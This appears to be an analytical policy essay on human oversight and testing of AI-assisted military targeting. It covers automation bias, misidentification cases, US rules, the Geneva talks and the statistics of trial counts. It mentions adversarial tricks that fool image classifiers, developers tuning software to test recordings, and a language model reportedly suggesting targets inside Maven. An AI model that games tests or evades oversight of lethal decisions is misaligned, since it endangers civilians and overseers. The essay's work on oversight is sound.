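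Experience doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites one study in which inexperienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system, but another in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than novices. Better machines can also make people less careful. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

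People can also wrongly ignore a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes* as an example, saying that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected that identification. In fact, Aegis recorded accurate data but didn't identify the aircraft.

### Conditions for a useful check

The cases and experiments suggest that a reviewer needs enough time, a separate source of information, knowledge of the system's faults, a manageable workload and real authority to refuse. Each of these was missing in at least one case.

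More time would probably have saved the Tornado in 2003, but the strike cell in Kabul had eight hours and still got it wrong. Time helps if new evidence can arrive, or if somebody uses it to look for evidence against the label. The 20 seconds per target that an officer reported for Lavender allow neither. (Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such short reviews were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted.)

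A second source is a useful check on a target identification only if it can be right when the first is wrong. The radar aircraft over Iraq met this condition, because it received the Black Hawks' friendly replies when the F-15s' equipment mostly failed to. The second Patriot battery that seemed to confirm a missile before Nathan White's death may not have met it, if the same interference misled both batteries. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews research on how people come to trust automated output too much. According to Kahn and colleagues' summary of the review, the designs that work best make people verify the output independently, while simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

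The crew of the *Gettysburg* didn't know that its IFF was faulty, and Patriot crews went to war without being warned that the software could confuse aircraft with missiles. The cadets' results suggest that trained people do use information about reliability. But general information about IFF's reliability would not have been enough for the *Gettysburg*'s crew, who needed to know that the equipment was failing that night.

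Workload is easy to calculate and seldom published. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven Smart System to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nobody has said how many people checked the 1,000 or more Iranian targets that the military struck with Maven's help in one day. If 20 people had each worked 12 hours, they would have had about 14 minutes per target for everything, including the check:

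**20 × 12 × 60 / 1,000 = 14.4 minutes**

Giving each target an hour of one person's time would have taken about 83 people. An hour might have been enough to compare old and new satellite pictures of the Minab school.

Reviewers who rarely see an error may stop checking carefully. In 2026, only about one in 170 London police face-recognition alerts was false, so an officer may not look hard at each one, though on the street the officer can at least ask the person's name.

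A reviewer's authority to refuse has to work in practice. A week before the Black Hawk shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored the officer who called off their intercept, and commanders reportedly went ahead with the Minab strike despite warnings about old intelligence. A system that holds fire until the reviewer agrees would protect that authority better than one that fires unless someone objects forcefully enough to stop it.

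Armies could check whether reviewers use their authority to reject targets by recording how often they do so. If one name in ten on Lavender's list was wrong, effective reviewers should have rejected about one in ten. If a reviewer approves every proposal, either the system is almost never wrong or the reviewer isn't checking.

### Control before the moment of firing

Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA who has studied civilian casualties in American operations, argues that the debate focuses too much on the final decision to fire. He thinks people can do more to prevent mistakes earlier, when they gather intelligence, plan the mission and limit where and when a weapon may be used.

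The Minab strike is strong evidence that human judgment is needed before the final moments of an attack. The error was already on the target list, so a person watching the missile's last seconds would have seen it heading for the building the planners had chosen. The Tornado shootdown also supports this, because somebody could have tightened Patriot's criteria for classifying something as a missile months before the war, when no crew was under pressure.

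Decisions made in advance go out of date, as they did when commanders reassigned strike aircraft on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown. They also cannot establish whether a particular man has just surrendered. If nobody will review the attack itself, the last human decision should come close enough to the attack that little can change in between. That gap could be hours for a fixed radar on an empty coast, but on a street it may be seconds, and a decision made that late is hardly different from approving the attack.

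### When there are only seconds

Missile defence is the best case for letting a machine fire without approval. If a dozen missiles with a four-minute flight time arrive together, a crew has at most 20 seconds for each. Requiring a careful check of each one means letting some of them hit.

People can still exercise judgment here by deciding when to switch on the automatic mode, which flight paths indicate a missile, and which corridors friendly aircraft use. They can also switch the mode off once missile attacks stop. These decisions require the same conditions as a check at the moment of firing, including accurate information about faults.

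This argument doesn't extend far beyond missile defence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy because AI processes information faster than any human team, but warns about proposals to move autonomous targeting from constrained air defence into cities and ground operations. Many targets there are not urgent. The school in Minab was a fixed building on a list, and +972's sources described bombing men in their homes. An army that says it has only seconds for such attacks has usually created the time pressure itself by deciding how many targets to hit in a day.

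### The American rules

The main American rule, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires designers of these weapons to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted by First Amendment Watch).

Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the directive as requiring human oversight, but the wording doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment by choosing where and when to launch a weapon that then selects its own targets. That may be appropriate for a missile battery. Whether it is appropriate in a town depends on the conditions above, and the phrase sets no minimum for any of them. (Other parts of the directive deal with training and testing.)

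The wording may soon change. President Trump ordered an update in June 2026 to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego asked what would offset the risks if the revision limited human judgment or shortened testing. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, Vincent reports.

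Trump has described a stricter rule. According to Good Morning America (2026), he told Time magazine in April that he wouldn't allow AI to make lethal decisions, and called them decisions for a president. No president could personally review 1,000 targets a day, so in practice the rule depends on what his officers have time to check.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive also doesn't cover decision-support systems. They attribute this omission to the assumption that such systems preserve human judgment because they only make recommendations. That assumption is mistaken, they argue, because people under time pressure find it hard to verify the recommendations independently. The gap is large, since Maven's target recommendations fall outside the rule, and so would an American version of Lavender, even if its reviewers approved every name.

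NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but doesn't explain what that judgment would involve. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, which could eventually provide some of the missing error counts. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the bill would require a study of whether using AI erodes soldiers' essential skills. Such erosion would matter because a reviewer who can no longer recognise an aircraft unaided has little basis for disagreeing with the machine. The House version contains less, and these rules may not survive in the final law.

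On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and the Institute for Innovative Governance. According to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI.

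Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that automation bias and opaque software weaken people's ability to apply the law, and that civilians will be less protected if armies treat a probability as a legal assessment. For example, officers using Lavender reportedly adopted a whole list after checking a sample. Human judgments about targets are uncertain too, and a stated probability at least shows how uncertain. The mistake is to rely on that probability instead of asking whether the person is a lawful target.

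### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, Jurist reports. Delegates gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, but left open whether it will be binding.

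| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| United States | Preferred voluntary, non-binding norms to immediate treaty prohibitions |
| Russia | Argued that the existing law of war already covers these weapons, and raised procedural objections |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Led the states seeking a binding protocol |
| International Committee of the Red Cross | Regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate, and wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" |

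The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The group called the result a diluted mandate, but the Swiss ambassador who presided called it a "significant step forward".

Russia is right that the law of war already applies, including the duty to verify targets. But that duty doesn't specify how much time or information a person needs to review a machine's proposal. "Meaningful human control" doesn't either, unless the drafters define "meaningful".

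Some less prominent texts are more specific. The experts' provisional draft of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A non-binding political declaration that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training people to understand what their systems can and can't do. This training would teach people about their systems' faults, but it wouldn't reduce their workload or give them a separate source of information.

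Whether the new instrument is binding will affect how seriously armies take it, but its definition of human control matters at least as much. If Central Command's account is right, people ordered the launches that killed Nathan White in 2003, and a binding treaty that required only human approval would have allowed those launches.

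## What testing would have to show

If people can't reliably catch a weapon's mistakes, an army needs to know its error rate before using the weapon. Estimating that rate takes more trials when mistakes are rarer.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks a share f of the non-targets it meets. The chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a mistake is (1 − f)ⁿ. Testers usually want to rule out any error rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives, for small f:

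**f ≈ 3 / n**

(The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20.) So 300 error-free trials support only the claim that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing that a system meets the limits worked out earlier for particular missions would take far more trials.

| Error rate per encounter to rule out | Mission | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Fighting near friendly vehicles | 30,000 |
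| 1 in 41,000 | Air defence over Iraq in 2003, averaging under one wrong engagement | 123,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | Searching a town for five people | 600,000 |
| 1 in 800,000 | Air defence over Iraq, with a 95 percent chance of no wrong engagement | 2.4 million |

At 100 test flights a day, 123,000 trials would take nearly three and a half years. A single mistake would raise the number of trials needed to about 194,000. Even a weapon with an error rate one-tenth of the limit would have about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 123,000 trials.

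A developer can also cheat, perhaps without meaning to, by repeating a test and reporting only the best result. A weapon with a true error rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. If the developer runs the 300-trial test ten times, the chance of at least one error-free result rises to about 40 percent. Testers therefore have to publish the failed attempts too.

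A cheaper way to get trials is to connect the software to a working radar or camera, disconnect the weapon and record what it would have attacked. Every passing airliner then counts as a trial. Ordinary use can produce a lot of data. London's police cameras scanned 4.65 million faces and gave 17 false alerts, so the true rate of false alerts was probably between one in 170,000 and one in 470,000, if the alerts were independent. But in peacetime an air-defence system would mostly encounter airliners with working transponders, which are easy to identify.

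### Why repeated trials count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that each trial is a fresh chance to fail. Driving the same truck past a sensor a thousand times mostly tests the sensor on that truck. A common approximation for the number of independent trials that a test is worth is:

**Effective trials = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here m is the number of trials with each truck, and ρ measures how alike the results for one truck are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If testers drive 100 trucks past the weapon 1,230 times each, they get 123,000 trials. If ρ is 0.1, these provide as much evidence as about 990 independent trials, enough to rule out an error rate of one in 330. The same number of trials using 12,300 trucks ten times each would be equivalent to about 65,000 independent trials. Money spent on testing more kinds of vehicles, places and weather therefore provides more evidence than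 money spent on repetition.

### What simulation can add

Simulation is the obvious way to run millions of trials. It is very good at finding failures, and testers can use it to recreate equipment faults or crowded airspace without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, recommends combining live equipment with simulation for this purpose. It also requires testers to check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its surroundings.

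A clean record in a simulator only limits the error rate for situations that its programmers thought of. Suppose a simulator accurately represents 99.9 percent of the encounters a weapon will have, and the weapon never errs in those. If it wrongly attacks one in 20 of the remaining non-targets, its overall error rate is:

**0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000**

That is twice the limit for Iraq, and no number of simulated trials would reveal it. Live tests are needed to check whether the simulator predicts real results, especially in conditions its programmers did not use when building it.

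### Why the rate changes in combat

A measured error rate is an average over the test conditions. Suppose a weapon wrongly attacks one non-target in 100,000 in clear air and one in 1,000 in dust. If 1 percent of the test encounters are in dust, the measured rate is about one in 50,000. In a campaign where half the encounters are in dust, the same weapon running the same software has an error rate of about one in 2,000, which is 25 times higher.

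Accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. Maven's accuracy roughly halved in bad weather. In the *GaitFace* experiment, swapping a zoom lens for an ordinary one raised the miss rate from at most 2.5 percent to at least 37 percent, even at a more lenient threshold. Neither result shows how much more often a weapon would attack a non-target in new conditions, which is the most relevant number for a weapon.

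Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes a UN research institute's report on military autonomy, which calls conflict environments "harsh, dynamic and adversarial". In a 2020 sales demonstration, a company's targeting software marked a person in a car park and a tree as identical targets. This anecdote gives no error rate, but soldiers who know about such a confusion can watch for it. A test is therefore useful for identifying the software's mistakes as well as measuring how often they occur.

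Deliberate deception is harder to test for, because the 3/n rule assumes that encounters in combat come from the same mixture as those in the test. Researchers have made an image-recognition program label an apple an iPod by attaching a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to the apple, and an enemy who finds a similar trick can keep using it. A separate team should try to fool the weapon, and testers should report how long the team needed.

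Updates cause a similar difficulty, because the trials tested the old software. The manual acknowledges that training on identical data can produce different models, and that compressing a model to fit the weapon's computer may change how the model behaves. Testers can quickly replay recorded encounters to each new version. But if developers can see the recordings, they will tune the software to them, and a clean result will be weaker evidence with each version.

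### What the cases say a test should include

Most of the failures described so far would have been possible to stage in advance.

| Case | Condition to test |
|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003: about 4,000 friendly sorties for each missile engaged | Long periods of friendly traffic, with a rare real attack |
| *Gettysburg*, 2024: faults in IFF that the crew did not know about | Missing or outdated IFF replies, with no warning to the crew |
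| Black Hawks, 1994: helicopters in the zone before the fighters | Friendly aircraft that are early, late or off their route |
| The F/A-18 lost in 2003: two batteries reporting a missile that may not have existed | Several connected units, with a false track fed to some of them |
| Minab, 2026: a school on a list of military sites | Target lists with planted errors |

The mix of friends and enemies in a test matters mainly because it affects how the crew behaves. Software alone could be tested with half its objects as targets, because testers can use f and the hit rate to calculate the share of wrong attacks for any other mix. But a crew that expects an attack every few minutes will behave differently from one that has seen only airliners for a month.

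According to Hawley, nobody tested the general assumption that operators would compensate for Patriot's known misclassifications. When he evaluated the later software, the testers still treated crew performance as a secondary matter that questionnaires could mostly cover. Crews new to a system often don't know what they are missing, so their opinions are a poor substitute for counting their mistakes.

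Hawley also wants crews to be properly trained before a test, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the software or poor training caused an error. That conflicts with testing the ordinary crews who will go to war. It would be best to test both, using expert crews to learn what the weapon can do and crews with standard training to learn how it will probably perform in war. If only the experts avoid shooting friendly forces, the army has to change either the training or the weapon.

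For a weapon that recognises people, testers need separate results for each population group. An average would have hidden the gap between white volunteers and Black women in the test of the British police database software. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 takes 30,000 independent people per group, or 180,000 for six groups. Close relatives of the people on the list should be another group.

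For each test condition, the report should give the number of non-targets the weapon encountered, how many of them it attacked, the number of real targets present and how many of them it found. Readers can use these counts to calculate the per-encounter and per-engagement error rates, both for the test and for a place with a different base rate. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not match its performance in operations, so testers should also count mistakes by the whole system, including its crew, communications and target list.

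### What the rules require

The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, now under revision, requires every such weapon to go through realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures, however the Pentagon buys it. Later changes to a weapon require further tests to confirm that its safety features still work. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding.

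The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which, it reasonably adds, doesn't mean avoiding risk by never engaging anything. It makes a senior official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but sets none itself.

Weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing, if an operator supervises them and they target only objects. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although it provides some of the best evidence that such weapons misidentify friendly forces. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required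 to undergo the review.

The definition of an unintended engagement is also too narrow for some of the errors in this history, because it covers only force against people or objects that commanders or operators "did not intend to be the targets". On a literal reading, an autonomous weapon that destroyed a wrongly listed school like the one in Minab would have done what its commanders intended, and a tester could score the strike as a success.

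The 2024 manual is more specific about method. Testers must withhold a set of data from developers, and it must include conditions unlike those in the training data. They should also evaluate whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. These are good rules, and several address failures seen with Patriot.

But the manual doesn't set a sample size or an error limit either. It names accuracy, precision and recall as measures, and programmes must add others to suit the mission. Recall is the share of real targets that the system declares. Precision is the share of declared targets that are real, so it depends on how many real targets the testers included. None of the three is the error rate per encounter. The manual also doesn't yet apply to generative AI, so it wouldn't cover a language model that suggests targets, as Claude reportedly did inside Maven.

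The directive also requires a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires member states, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. It sets no numerical limit on errors. A lawyer can hardly judge whether a weapon can distinguish civilians from fighters without knowing its error rate in the places where the army plans to use it, so the legal review depends on good testing.

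The rules could require each programme to state its own limit, the mission it applies to and the number of trials supporting it, since no single limit would suit every weapon.

### Cuts to the independent testers

Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had failed in use or in testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to it. He expected them to save $300 million a year and reduce bureaucracy, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

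GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the testing office's authorised civilian posts by area, which add up to 89 before the cuts, 30 just after them and 45 by January 2026. An August letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO for a higher starting figure of 126. The two totals may not cover the same posts, but both sources show a drop to 30. The number of weapon programmes the testing office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

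Autonomous weapons bought through fast-track purchasing may be especially likely to escape this oversight. The letter, from two Democratic critics of the cuts, quotes GAO's finding that the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026. The directive's testing rules still apply to the rest, but the armed service that wants the weapon would judge its own tests.

By the end of July the office had also removed all its public annual reports from its website, including DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), issued in March. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reports that members of Congress are demanding an explanation. Outsiders know from annual reports like these that Patriot's training problems recurred in test after test.

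Congress, by contrast, passed a law for fiscal year 2026 that requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The next budget request nevertheless proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions.

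### The cost of waiting

Long tests can also lead to deaths by delaying new defences. In a November 2026 memo, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, quotes him as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. A drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March. If a new defence would save one life a month, about 42 people it could have saved would die during three and a half years of testing before use.

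Recording the harm caused by delay is sensible, but an official who must report every refusal but not mistaken approvals will approve too much. The Pentagon should record the risk of mistaken attacks in the same place.

Testing also doesn't have to finish before any use begins. GAO recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers early and test repeatedly during development. An army can then field a weapon in stages, with limits that depend on the evidence so far. If W is the average number of wrong attacks it will accept in a stage, and the weapon has had n clean independent trials, the number of non-targets it may meet is:

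**N = W × n / 3**

After 30,000 trials without an error, and with an allowance of 0.1 wrong attacks, the weapon may encounter 1,000 non-targets. Reaching that limit could take months on an empty coast, but would have taken less than a week over the Gulf in 1988, when there were more than 1,000 airline flights a week. Those 1,000 encounters add only about 3 percent to the evidence, so most of the new trials still have to come from running the software with the weapon disconnected, or with a person approving each shot.

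Testing works only if someone finds out what the weapon hit. The Pentagon defended the Kabul strike until journalists investigated, and an error nobody noticed would be counted as a success. The Senate draft would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses matter because they are more common than losses, as they were on the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

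The army should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the weapon. If a claimed error rate of one in 10,000 is correct, there is only about a 5 percent chance of a wrong attack in the first 500 encounters. A wrong attack that early is therefore reason enough to suspend autonomous fire during an investigation. The 2024 manual supports ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. Commanders will need the earlier version or safer mode, because few would switch off their only defence against drones after one mistake.
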